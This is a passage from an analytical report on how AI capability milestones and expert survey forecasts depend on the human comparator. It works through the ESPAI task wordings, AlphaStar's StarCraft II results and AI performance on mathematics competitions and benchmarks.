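| Voice actor | Reading aloud, judged by an expert listener (9.0) |
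| A particular singer, such as Taylor Swift | Producing a song that passes as the singer's own (10.8) |
| Expert with internet access | Simple factual questions (7.2); open-ended factual questions (9.8) |
| Team of human experts | Translating a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual text (16.6) |
| Fastest runners | A five-kilometre race, using a two-legged robot (11.8) |
| Best players or entrants | Angry Birds (3.0); StarCraft II (6.0); Go, with limited practice (17.6); the Putnam mathematics competition (33.8) |
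| A market, tournament, school or journal | Winning the World Series of Poker (3.6); a school history essay (9.6); a US Top 40 song (11.4); a bestseller (33.0); publishable theorems (43.4) |

The other nine tasks are defined without a comparison to human performance. They include assembling any Lego set and explaining a program's moves in a game to a layman's satisfaction.

The main figure in the 2018 article plots 18 of the 32 tasks, and its caption describes every one as matching or surpassing expert or professional performance. The full wordings, in a table at the back, contradict this. AI has to match somebody with no skill as a translator for translation, and a typical human for transcription. The school essay only has to earn high grades from a teacher, and two of the plotted tasks have no human comparator at all. Laundry is a borderline case because the median shop employee folds clothes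 for a living but is hardly an expert in the sense that a surgeon is.

The mistake matters because most readers of a survey see its charts and not its appendix. In 2016, AI researchers forecast that machines would match bilingual amateurs at translation by 2024, and the survey had no question about ordinary translation by professionals. Someone who trusted the caption would conclude that the forecast was about professional translators.

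Some of the wordings are also vague about which people the AI is compared with. "A typical human" presumably means the median adult, but it could also mean the median person who does the task. The difference is large for transcription, because most adults have never transcribed a recording and some people do it all day. "The best players" could mean the top ten, the top hundred or the reigning champion.

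Most of the game tasks also lack a pass criterion. The questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a win rate only for StarCraft, where the AI must win at least half the time. For Go, the AI has to "defeat the best Go players", which could mean one game or a whole match.

Extra conditions can change a milestone's date more than the choice of human comparator does. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the 2016 survey began, so the researchers added a condition that the program could train on only as many games as the best human players have played. They estimated in the questionnaire that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo had played a hundred million. Respondents thought the task would take 17.6 years with that limit, whereas AlphaGo beat the world number one without it within a year.

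### Bestseller lists and other outside tests

For five of the tasks, the researchers used an outside test, such as a bestseller list or a mathematics journal, instead of choosing a human for comparison. The advantage is that somebody else has already set the standard, but it is much harder to say where in the human range these standards fall.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that commercial success is a poor test of an AI novel, because a book can sell for reasons unrelated to its quality. The essay's example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, written by a simple program called Racter and published in 1984, most likely only because a computer had written it. If publication had been the milestone, AI would have counted as matching human authors about forty years ago.

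The ESPAI wording partly avoids this problem by asking for a novel or short story "good enough" to make the *New York Times* list. A good novel would count even if nobody bought it, and a book that sold only as a novelty would not. But someone then has to judge whether an unsold book was good enough, and the list was used to avoid relying on such judgements.

The poker task has a similar weakness, because tournament results depend heavily on luck. A player who is far from the best can win the World Series of Poker, so playing "well enough to win" may be a lower standard than it seems. The school essay must earn high grades, but the wording doesn't specify the school or how strict the teacher is.

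The bestseller forecast was also unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that a new group of researchers, surveyed in 2019, gave even odds of reaching the milestone by 2034. It gives the 2016 survey's date as 2059, whereas the 2018 article reported 2049 from the same survey. The dates differ by ten years only because Grace's team averaged the respondents' curves, while Zhang's team took the median of the numbers that define each curve, which gives extreme answers less weight.

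### Why the forecasts give no crossing time

In the table, the median forecast is 8.0 years for the five tasks that involve novices, bilingual amateurs or typical humans, and 11.8 years for the five that involve the best players, the best Putnam entrants or the fastest runners. Because the two groups contain different tasks, the 3.8-year difference may not be an expected crossing time.

Respondents expected AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, before it reached any other milestone on the list. They thought AI would take four times as long to play an unfamiliar game about as well as a novice. These forecasts show that researchers thought learning a new game quickly was harder for AI than mastering Angry Birds. Because the tasks are different, the gap between the forecasts doesn't measure how long AI would take to go from novice to champion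 at either one.

To estimate a crossing time, a survey would have to ask about the same task at two human skill levels and keep everything else the same. For example, it could ask when AI will transcribe a noisy recording as well as a typical adult, and when it will do so as well as a professional transcriber. None of the 32 tasks is paired with another that differs only in skill level.

The two Atari tasks come closest. One requires AI to outperform novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of training play, which respondents thought would take 6.6 years. The other requires it to outperform professional game testers on all the games, which they thought would take 8.8 years. The difference suggests that AI would take 2.2 years to go from novice to professional.

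The comparator is only one of three differences between the two tasks. The professional task also covers all the games instead of half, which makes it harder and lengthens the gap. Its lack of a limit on training time shortens the gap by making the task easier. The two forecasts don't show how large either effect is.

The time limit seems to have mattered a great deal. According to the questionnaire, an earlier program had already outperformed professional testers on 47% of Atari games after hundreds of hours of play. A program that good could probably have beaten novices on half of them. Without the 20-minute limit, the novice task would have been more or less complete when the survey began, and the gap between the two tasks would have been nearly nine years. If both tasks had covered about half the games with no time limit, AI would already have reached both levels, and the gap would have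 been close to zero.

The gap also depends on whose answers are counted. The figures of 6.6 and 8.8 years combine both ways of asking the question and come from random groups of only 33 and 38 people. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the respondents' median dates for a 50% chance as 2021 for the novice task and 2026 for the professional one, a gap of five years. In the 2022 survey both medians were 2027, which would make the gap zero. Zhang and colleagues' method puts the 2016 forecast for the professional task in late 2033, more than eight years later than Grace's team put it. Each of these changes is about as large as the original 2.2-year gap, or larger.

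Two milestones use an expert with internet access as the comparator and differ only in the kind of question asked. One covers simple facts, such as the number of lizard species in Great Britain, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave is on. The forecasts for the two differed by 2.6 years, slightly more than the difference between the Atari tasks.

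### Definitions of human-level AI

Surveys also ask when AI will reach human level in general, and the answers get far more attention than the forecasts for tasks like laundry or Lego. Like the questions about single tasks, these questions need to specify which humans the AI is compared with, but they also need to specify how much of human work it must be able to do.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Grace and colleagues, the survey's definition required a machine to be able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Read literally, a machine could meet this standard in surgery or flying an airliner while doing the job badly, because a typical human can't do either. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession, but that isn't in the definition.

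Grace and colleagues based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's but made it much more demanding. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition required machines to perform "at least as well" in "most professions" and set no condition on cost. A machine that did everything better than people but cost more to run would therefore meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not this one.

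The comparison group is still unclear, because "human workers" could mean typical workers or all of them. A machine that is better than every worker at every task must beat the world's best surgeon, chess player and violinist. The milestone might arrive years earlier if the machine only has to be better than typical workers. In chess, the step from grandmaster strength to beating the world champion took about nine years.

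In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be better than "the median human paid to do that task" at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Of the three definitions, this one specifies most clearly which human AI is compared with. It excludes people who have never tried the job, and it doesn't require AI to beat the best workers.

| Milestone | Work covered | Comparator | Must AI be cheaper? | Survey and year with an even chance |
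|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machine intelligence | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | No | 2019 survey: 2060 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 2016: 2061; 2022: 2060; 2023: 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | 2016: 2136; 2022: 2164; 2023: 2116 |

Grace and colleagues point out that earlier surveys should have produced earlier dates because they asked about easier milestones. The forecasts fit that pattern. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and found that most forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but that those since 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. The surveys also differed in whom they asked and when, so the stricter wording of the later ones may not be the reason.

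The 2019 survey produced practically the same forecast as the 2016 survey, although its milestone was easier in every respect. It set a lower human standard, covered less work and didn't require machines to be cheap. Zhang and colleagues applied their own method of combining answers to both surveys and got 2058 for the harder milestone and 2060 for the easier one. Researchers may have become more pessimistic between the surveys, which would have offset the easier wording. There is some evidence for this from 49 people who answered the harder question in both surveys. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could be chance in so small a group. Alternatively, respondents may have pictured "human-level AI" in general and paid little attention to which humans the question specified.

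The gap between the last two rows of the table makes the second explanation more believable. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be very close to doing so. But in all three ESPAI surveys, respondents put full automation of labour more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and jobs got different answers. One possible explanation is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs also came after several others about particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Grace and colleagues add in their preprint that some respondents may have been forecasting when employers would adopt the machines,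 although the instructions told them not to. None of these explanations involves the human comparator, which is the same in both questions.

The 2023 survey included a third way to estimate when AI will reach human level. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to "roughly human level abilities" their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for high-level machine intelligence and 93 for full automation. The 19-year figure is for single research areas, so it should be the earliest of the three. But "roughly human level" is the vaguest standard in the survey, since each respondent could imagine a different human.

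The format of the question changed forecasts substantially even when the definition stayed the same. In 2023, people asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years. Because this effect is so large, comparing forecasts from two surveys can show how much a change of comparator matters only if the same kind of people answer both versions in the same format.

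The human workers that AI is compared with may also change as AI improves. Second Thoughts observes that as machines take over parts of a job, the job description shifts towards whatever they still can't do. A typical worker in 2040 would then do different work from one in 2016. The ESPAI questions about individual occupations avoid some of this problem by asking about "present-day occupations", but the definition of high-level machine intelligence isn't tied to the present day.

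### How reviewers scored the 2016 forecasts

By 2023 enough time had passed to check some of the forecasts. Alexander judged that AI had achieved 11 of the 32 tasks and compared the dates with the respondents' median forecasts. He found that about as many milestones had come earlier than expected as had come later. The respondents were badly wrong only about Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

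The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. AI had already reached nine of the milestones or reached them within months, and respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. They expected AI to be good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. Alexander suspects that, whatever the year, researchers say about three years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for tasks of medium difficulty and about fifty for hard ones. If he is right, a comparator affects a forecast mainly by making the task sound easier or harder.

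All of these scores depend on what counts as achieving a task. The Angry Birds forecast, for example, may not have been wrong. Respondents were forecasting when a leading laboratory could beat the best players within a year of trying, and quite possibly one could have done so by 2023 if it had tried. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 survey by asking when someone would achieve a milestone and make the result public. Those forecasts are easier to score, but they also depend on which milestones laboratories find worth pursuing.

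Reviewers can disagree about a comparator that looks precise, such as the professional game testers in the Atari task. Zhang and colleagues counted the task as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the standard human benchmark for Atari games. Alexander still listed it as unachieved three years later. He described the task as beating "the best human Atari players", but the original wording only requires outperforming professional game testers, who aren't selected for being the best in the world. Alexander doesn't explain his decision, so the stricter description may not be the reason for it. They could also disagree about whether a standard set of games counts as "all Atari games".

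He made the same kind of change to the laundry task, replacing the median shop employee with "as well as the best humans" as the standard for folding. This probably made no difference in 2023, when robots were still slow at folding clothes. But a better robot that only matched the median employee would pass the original test and fail his version.

Alexander's table of the 2016 forecasts lists transcription as achieved in 2022, but his table of the 2022 forecasts lists it as unachieved. Other reviewers also disagreed about it, until one of them realised they had misremembered the question. OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper, released in 2022, came close to professional transcribers but didn't quite match them overall, so anyone comparing it with professionals could reasonably say that AI had fallen just short. But the question was about a typical human, who would make more mistakes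 than a professional, so Whisper had a good claim to have passed, at least on recordings without much background noise.

The reviewers struggled most with "the best human Starcraft 2 players", because by 2019 a program could beat most professionals but had not shown it could beat the best.

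## StarCraft II: a strong professional, the top 0.2% or the best player

That program was AlphaStar, from DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army to destroy the opponent's base. Both players act at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which are so different that professionals usually specialise in one.

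### Ten wins in December 2018

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by five games to none. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when *AlphaStar* (2019) called the program the first AI to defeat a top professional.

TLO normally plays Zerg but used Protoss for the match, so MaNa, a Protoss specialist, is the better comparison. DeepMind put him among the ten strongest Protoss players. According to Korzekwa, MaNa seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit. That circuit didn't include South Korea, which had a separate league and had produced every world champion before that year, so MaNa would have placed lower in a worldwide ranking.

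AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa probably wasn't luck, but he faced a different AlphaStar program in each game, so he had little chance to use what he learned about one against the next. In a live game on 24 January, he beat a newer version after finding that it managed its army badly when he harassed its base. That version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the ones that had beaten him, and it had a restricted view of the map.

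### Speed and sight as part of the end point

The December version of AlphaStar could see everything within sight of its own forces at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. It could also give orders without a mouse or keyboard. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, citing its average of 277 actions a minute against MaNa's 390.

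*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) showed why that average is misleading. MaNa reached his highest speeds early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battles, where every action mattered. In each of its wins over MaNa, it reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more over five seconds of combat. In 15 games between professionals, combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. One professional won with a combat peak of 215, and Korzekwa found no clear case of a human exceeding 450 on useful combat actions alone.

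Korzekwa judged that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match, but admitted that careful combat orders were hard to separate from routine ones. Five days after publishing its announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

Speed is part of the skill in StarCraft, so a milestone has to specify how fast the program may act. This matters much less in chess, where moving the pieces faster doesn't make the moves better. A speed limit makes sense if the game is being used to measure planning and judgement, because computers were already faster than people. There is no reason for one if the question is whether machines can beat people at the game as it is sold.

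In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the limits that DeepMind adopted, in consultation with professional players, for its next test. They concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in matches between humans and computers. The new version of AlphaStar had to move a camera, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw.

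The cap on actions is looser than it sounds. Each action under the cap combines choosing a unit, an order and a target, so the game may count it as three, according to a second DeepMind announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019). The cap therefore allows up to 792 actions a minute by the game's count. AlphaStar usually stayed well below that, averaging 200 to 259 depending on its race, fewer than its human opponents. It still had some advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map, but TLO, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, thought its play felt fair.

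### What the top 0.2% means

In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played under these limits on the game's public European server, using anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part. It reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, reserved for the top 200 players in each region. Vinyals and colleagues report that it ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 players active enough to have a league place, and they put its average position at the top 0.15%.

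Even at these percentages, more than a hundred Europeans may have ranked above AlphaStar, since 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 people and 0.15% is 135. That doesn't count anyone on the Korean server. The percentages also depend on how many casual players are active. If half of them stopped playing, AlphaStar would drop to about the top 0.4%, even if it played just as well as before.

The ratings allow a direct comparison with a professional. The server's rating system works much like Elo. For two players with well-established ratings r and s, it gives the first player's chance of winning as

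Φ((r − s) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO's rating was 6,336.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Predicted share of wins against TLO |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

Each of AlphaStar's ratings comes from only 30 games, so its standard error is about 130 points. The Protoss version may therefore have been as good as TLO, but the Zerg version was almost certainly worse. Korzekwa had made a similar guess from leaked replays, estimating that AlphaStar won most of its games against Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. By these ratings, AlphaStar under human-like limits was at or slightly below the level of TLO, the lower-ranked of the two professionals it had beaten in December.

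DeepMind's earlier estimates had been much higher. In January it reported that a version with the camera limit had exceeded 7,000 on its internal scale, well above both professionals. That version played only one race on one map, and the estimate came largely from games against other copies of AlphaStar. As with chess programs on the Swedish list, a rating from games against other programs did not reliably predict results against people.

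### The games against Serral

Joona Sotala, a Finnish player known as Serral, won the 2018 world championship. He played AlphaStar at the BlizzCon convention in late 2019, but accounts of the result differ. A participant in *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* wrote that the program won a best-of-five match, which requires three wins. Another account says that AlphaStar won two games out of three and that Serral was playing under heavy restrictions.

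Winning a best-of-five or at least two games out of three would not prove much, because a program has an even chance of doing either against an exact equal. It is also unclear whether Serral was the best human at the time, because the South Korean player Park Ryung Woo, known as Dark, won the 2019 championship. Serral has won more major titles since, which makes him a good candidate for the best player on record even if he wasn't the reigning champion.

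The participant also said that people could reliably beat AlphaStar with tactics designed to confuse a computer, even though it won when they played normally. If so, the result depends heavily on the length of the match. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that a best-of-five favours the program, but a hundred games over a month would favour the human, because AlphaStar didn't learn between games. Some leading players suspected that its win rate had levelled off because the same few Grandmasters kept playing against it.

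That probably doesn't explain its final rating, because DeepMind tested the final version in only 90 games and spread them over several accounts to keep its identity secret. For the same reasons, the test can't show how AlphaStar would have done against someone who had studied it, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. A human champion has to keep winning after rivals have studied hundreds of their games, so evidence that AI has passed the best human should include a long series against a prepared opponent.

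### Superhuman, champion or high professional

People have drawn very different conclusions from these results. Korzekwa writes that the MaNa match puts AlphaStar "at a broadly high professional level", and cautions that it may not have been stronger than MaNa overall. The table on the same page labels the period from 1998 to 2018 "beginner to superhuman". The evidence supports the text much better than the table, since beating a player outside the world's top ten can't show that a program is better than everyone.

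A widely read online compilation of AI milestones has the same inconsistency. One table gives 2019 as the "champion year" for StarCraft II, roughly when AI began to beat top human experts. A later list puts the game under "high-human" (programs better than most people) rather than "super-human" (programs better than all people).

*take that humans* goes further and lists StarCraft II with chess and Go as games at which AI has beaten humans. The StarCraft II result differs from the Go result, because AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in a formal match.

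Researchers also disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quotes Jon Dodge of Oregon State University calling it essentially superhuman, and Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, saying it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". The article reports that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player, but that DeepMind considered the challenge complete. Churchill's view fits the ratings better. Dodge's makes sense only if "superhuman" means better than nearly all humans, which is a common use of the word but a poor definition for the end of the human range.

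### How a reviewer scored the survey milestone

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI defined its StarCraft II milestone as beating the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. In February 2023, a reviewer scoring the 2016 forecasts marked the milestone as achieved because AlphaStar had beaten professionals. In March, the reviewer decided that "the best" meant the very best player and changed the verdict to unachieved.

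The milestone as worded required playing from video, which AlphaStar never did, because the game sent it a list of units and their properties. AlphaStar therefore failed the milestone no matter which humans it could beat, as Korzekwa had pointed out in 2019. The reviewer didn't need to settle who counts as the best player.

But the survey asked only what was feasible. One commenter argued that DeepMind could have added image recognition and removed the speed limit, which the survey's wording doesn't mention. This is a good argument, though faster play might not have been enough. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the speed limit in small-scale experiments, AlphaStar became weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting battles instead of learning varied strategies.

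In the same revision, the reviewer's overall Brier score for the survey respondents rose from 0.19 to 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The StarCraft decision did not contribute to the increase in error. Under the reviewer's method, the forecast for StarCraft counted as 50%, and a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The whole increase came from another task, explaining a program's moves in a game, which the reviewer changed to achieved at the same time. The forecast for that task counted as 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. If respondents had given the original StarCraft outcome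 a 90% chance, changing that verdict would have added just as much.

### A start date without a program

The start of the crossing is even less certain than the end. Korzekwa dates it to 1998, the year the original StarCraft came out. That game's built-in computer opponent could always see what the player was doing, so a win over a novice would be weak evidence of skill. The programmers Korzekwa consulted thought that a program that could beat a recent learner without cheating had been possible from the beginning.

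That makes 1998 the date when such a program was possible, while 2018 is the date when a program actually won. If both dates marked what was possible, the end date might be earlier, because a well-funded laboratory might have won sooner if it had tried. If both marked actual wins, the start date would need a record of a program beating novices, and Korzekwa cites none. Tools that let outside programs play the original game appeared in 2009, and annual contests between programs began the next year.

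The published crossing also starts in a different game and ends in StarCraft II. StarCraft II came out in 2010, so no program could have beaten a beginner at it before then. Counting from 2010 shortens the time to MaNa's defeat from twenty years to eight. By the time of AlphaStar, one of the game's built-in opponents played at about the level of the gold league, the third-lowest of seven, so programs had clearly passed beginners.

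According to Vinyals and colleagues, no earlier StarCraft program had beaten even strong casual players, although the best ones took tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map. In early November 2018 DeepMind showed AlphaStar learning to beat the hardest built-in opponent, and less than seven weeks later it beat MaNa, a strong professional. If the human range starts at a strong casual player, AI probably went from there to the level of a strong professional within a year.

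### Crossing times and the situation since 2019

| End point | Date | From the original game (1998) | From StarCraft II's release (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match win over a strong professional, with no camera limit | December 2018 | 20 years | 8 years |
| Top 0.2% in Europe, with camera and speed limits | August 2019 | 21 years | 9 years |
| At least half of games won against the best player, from video | No known result by December 2026 | more than 28 years | more than 16 years |

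The first two end points are only eight months apart, even though the second has much stricter conditions. Most of the uncertainty about the end date comes from the third.

In early 2019 Korzekwa asked a small group of friends and colleagues when a program would clearly beat the best humans while using only the screen image and playing at human speed. Their median answer was two years. As of 2026, there seems to be no public record of a program doing so. That is weak evidence about what AI could do now, because David Silver, who co-led the AlphaStar project, said after the Grandmaster result that the team might stop there, and AI has improved enormously since. Under the survey's definition, the milestone may have become feasible years ago without anyone demonstrating it.

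Results from other video games also depend on the conditions. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team battle game, beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, but under simplified rules and with fewer characters to choose from. In the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, Sony's program was reliably faster than the best human drivers by 2022. Lap times are easier to compare than StarCraft results because a driver can race alone against the clock, with no opponent looking for weaknesses.

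## Mathematics: from a student to the best entrant and beyond

Mathematics exams let people and programs compete without facing each other. They range from school quizzes to problems that only a few teenagers in the world can solve, so almost every level of skill has its own test. Language models passed most of these levels between 2022 and 2026. Their progress is fairly easy to date, and most of the uncertainty is about the humans they are compared with.

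### Six students and 20 problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Each problem has one final answer, such as a fraction, so a computer can mark it, and a model gets no credit for sound working. For a human comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator.

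A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got 8 right. A student with no strong feelings about the subject got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. The top score was 18, shared by a student who had competed several times in the US national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

The best model in 2021 got 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if trends continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to match the PhD student, and concluded that progress would probably depend on new methods. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 50% by attempting each problem many times and submitting its most common answer. With a single attempt it scored 34%, slightly worse than the PhD student.

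The table gives dates for both ways of scoring. Some of the later results come from a sample of 500 test problems.

| Human level | Score | Passed with many attempts per problem | Passed with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics | 40% | June 2022 (Minerva, 50%) | March 2023 (GPT-4, 42.5%) |
| Median of the six students | 72.5% | May 2023 (a version of GPT-4, 78%) | May 2024 (GPT-4o, 77%) |
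| Olympiad gold medallist | 90% | May 2024 (a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 91%) | September 2024 (o1, 95%) |

AI took 23 months to go from the PhD student's level to the gold medallist's with many attempts at each problem, and 18 months with one. Starting from the median student's level, it took a year with many attempts and four months with one. The single-attempt dates give a fairer comparison, because the students could submit only one answer to each problem.

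The human scores are imprecise because they are based on only 20 problems. The standard error is about 11 percentage points for the PhD student and 7 for the gold medallist. If the PhD student's true level was one standard error higher, GPT-4 had not reached it in March 2023, so the crossing started later and took less than 18 months.

At the upper end, the test was too easy to separate the gold medallist from someone who had competed only at national level. The medallist's only mistakes were slips in arithmetic, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that an expert with enough time should get everything right. A score of 90% therefore measures how accurately a gold medallist works at three minutes a problem, and barely measures the ability that won the medals. AI passed that score ten months before it reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad.

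### Why the median contestant is far above the median person

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for people under 20. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and must write full proofs.

Each country may send six people to the IMO. American students go through three rounds of national competitions to get onto the team, as *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes. AI was nearly perfect on the second round by April 2025, three months before it reached gold level at the IMO.

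According to IMO's *Results*, 321 of the 630 contestants in 2025 won medals, so the median contestant scored about 19 points, the minimum for a bronze. Contestants are typically among the six best school mathematicians in their country, yet their scores vary widely. The United Kingdom came equal eighth of 117 countries in 2026 with individual scores from 22 to a perfect 42 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026).

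Most people never learn to write a proof, so the median adult would probably score zero at the olympiad, which is too low to be a useful start point. The median contestant's score is usable, but measuring from there leaves out nearly all of the human range, including everyone who took the MATH test except perhaps the two who scored 18.

### From silver level to a perfect score

In July 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six problems, earning 28 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. However, they took two to three days, and people had first translated the problems into a formal language that the main system could read.

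A year later, models from Google and OpenAI solved five problems within the contestants' time limit and scored 35. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) contrasts the models with the five young people who got perfect scores.

AI first achieved perfect scores in July 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced scores of 42 out of 42. Companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had a time limit for submitting answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules barred human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers graded the proofs. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

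"Gold medal" and "best contestant" are different end points, and AI reached them a year apart. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, while about one in a hundred had a perfect score in 2026. In 2025 the models scored 35, the lowest score that earned gold. They tied with 46 contestants and finished behind 26.

The score needed for gold also changes every year. *IMO medal boundaries* explains that the contest's jury sets the medal cut-offs, and that people have long argued over how it should set them. Contestants with the same score get the same medal, so the share who win gold can't be exactly a twelfth. Between 2016 and 2025 the gold cut-off ranged from 24 points to 35. In 1987 it was 42, a perfect score, so the two end points were the same.

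The gold cut-off was 29 in 2026, six points below the 35 that only just won gold in 2025. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* puts a score of 36 in 14th place and 32 in 28th, so 35 would have ranked between them. Some of the difference between years reflects the difficulty of the paper, but a forecast that AI will "win gold" still depends on a standard that is set later.

A perfect score is a fixed target, but it can't show whether AI has passed the best contestants, or by how much. The seven people who scored 42 could have been better or worse than the models. There are signs that the models could have solved harder problems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the successful model was the lightest of the three in its family. An investor who gave the same exam to four other models said they all scored 42, though this was an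 informal test.

The best contestant isn't the best human mathematician either, because professionals are too old to enter. Of the 34 people who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, between 1990 and 2025, 11 had won gold at the olympiad. That number is high given how few people win olympiad gold, but about two thirds of the Fields medallists never did.

### The best Putnam entrants

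The Expert Survey on Progress in AI included the Putnam competition as one of its milestones. In 2016, surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants within 33.8 years, or by early 2050.

It took nine and a half years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, a result that *Riemann-Bench* (2026) also lists. The best human score that year was 90. A perfect score would have been only two points above the model's, so it hardly matters whether the standard is the best entrant of one year or of all time.

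The model may have seen some of the solutions, because the paper was nearly a year old by then and solutions had been online for most of that time. The perfect scores on new problems at the 2026 olympiad suggest that any such help moved the date by months, not years. The survey question was only about when the task would be feasible, so by that standard the milestone may have come before November 2025.

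Respondents had become more optimistic by 2023. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and the Putnam isn't one of them. This means respondents gave AI an even chance of succeeding there by some date before late 2033, but it needed only about two years.

The table combines the competition results. The MATH dates are for a single attempt.

| End point | From the PhD student's MATH score (March 2023) | From the median student's MATH score (May 2024) | From the median olympiad contestant (July 2024 or earlier) |
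|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold cut-off (July 2025) | 28 months | 14 months | at least 12 months |
| Best Putnam entrant (November 2025) | 32 months | 18 months | at least 16 months |
| Perfect olympiad score (July 2026) | 40 months | 26 months | at least 24 months |

Most of these figures start on one test and end on another, so they describe progress in competition mathematics generally. Only the first and last entries in the right-hand column start and end on the same contest.

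Even those two depend on the time limit. If Google's 2024 result doesn't count because its systems took days, the first known AI score above the median contestant's came in July 2025, and that score also reached gold. On that count, AI went from the median to gold in no measurable time and took another year to reach a perfect score.

### Eight teams on FrontierMath

School and undergraduate contests can't show how AI compares with people who have advanced training. The research group Epoch AI built a harder test, FrontierMath, with about 300 problems ranging from advanced undergraduate work to questions that challenge Fields medallists. As in MATH, each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check.

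Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About forty people took part. Some had PhDs or were in graduate school, and others were undergraduates with outstanding competition records. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* gives the date as 30 March 2025. OpenAI released o4-mini, the model in the comparison, 17 days later.

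| Participant | Share of the 23 problems | Estimate for the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team | 13% | not given |
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% (actual score 19%) |
| Highest-scoring team | 26% | not given |
| All teams pooled | 35% | about 52% |

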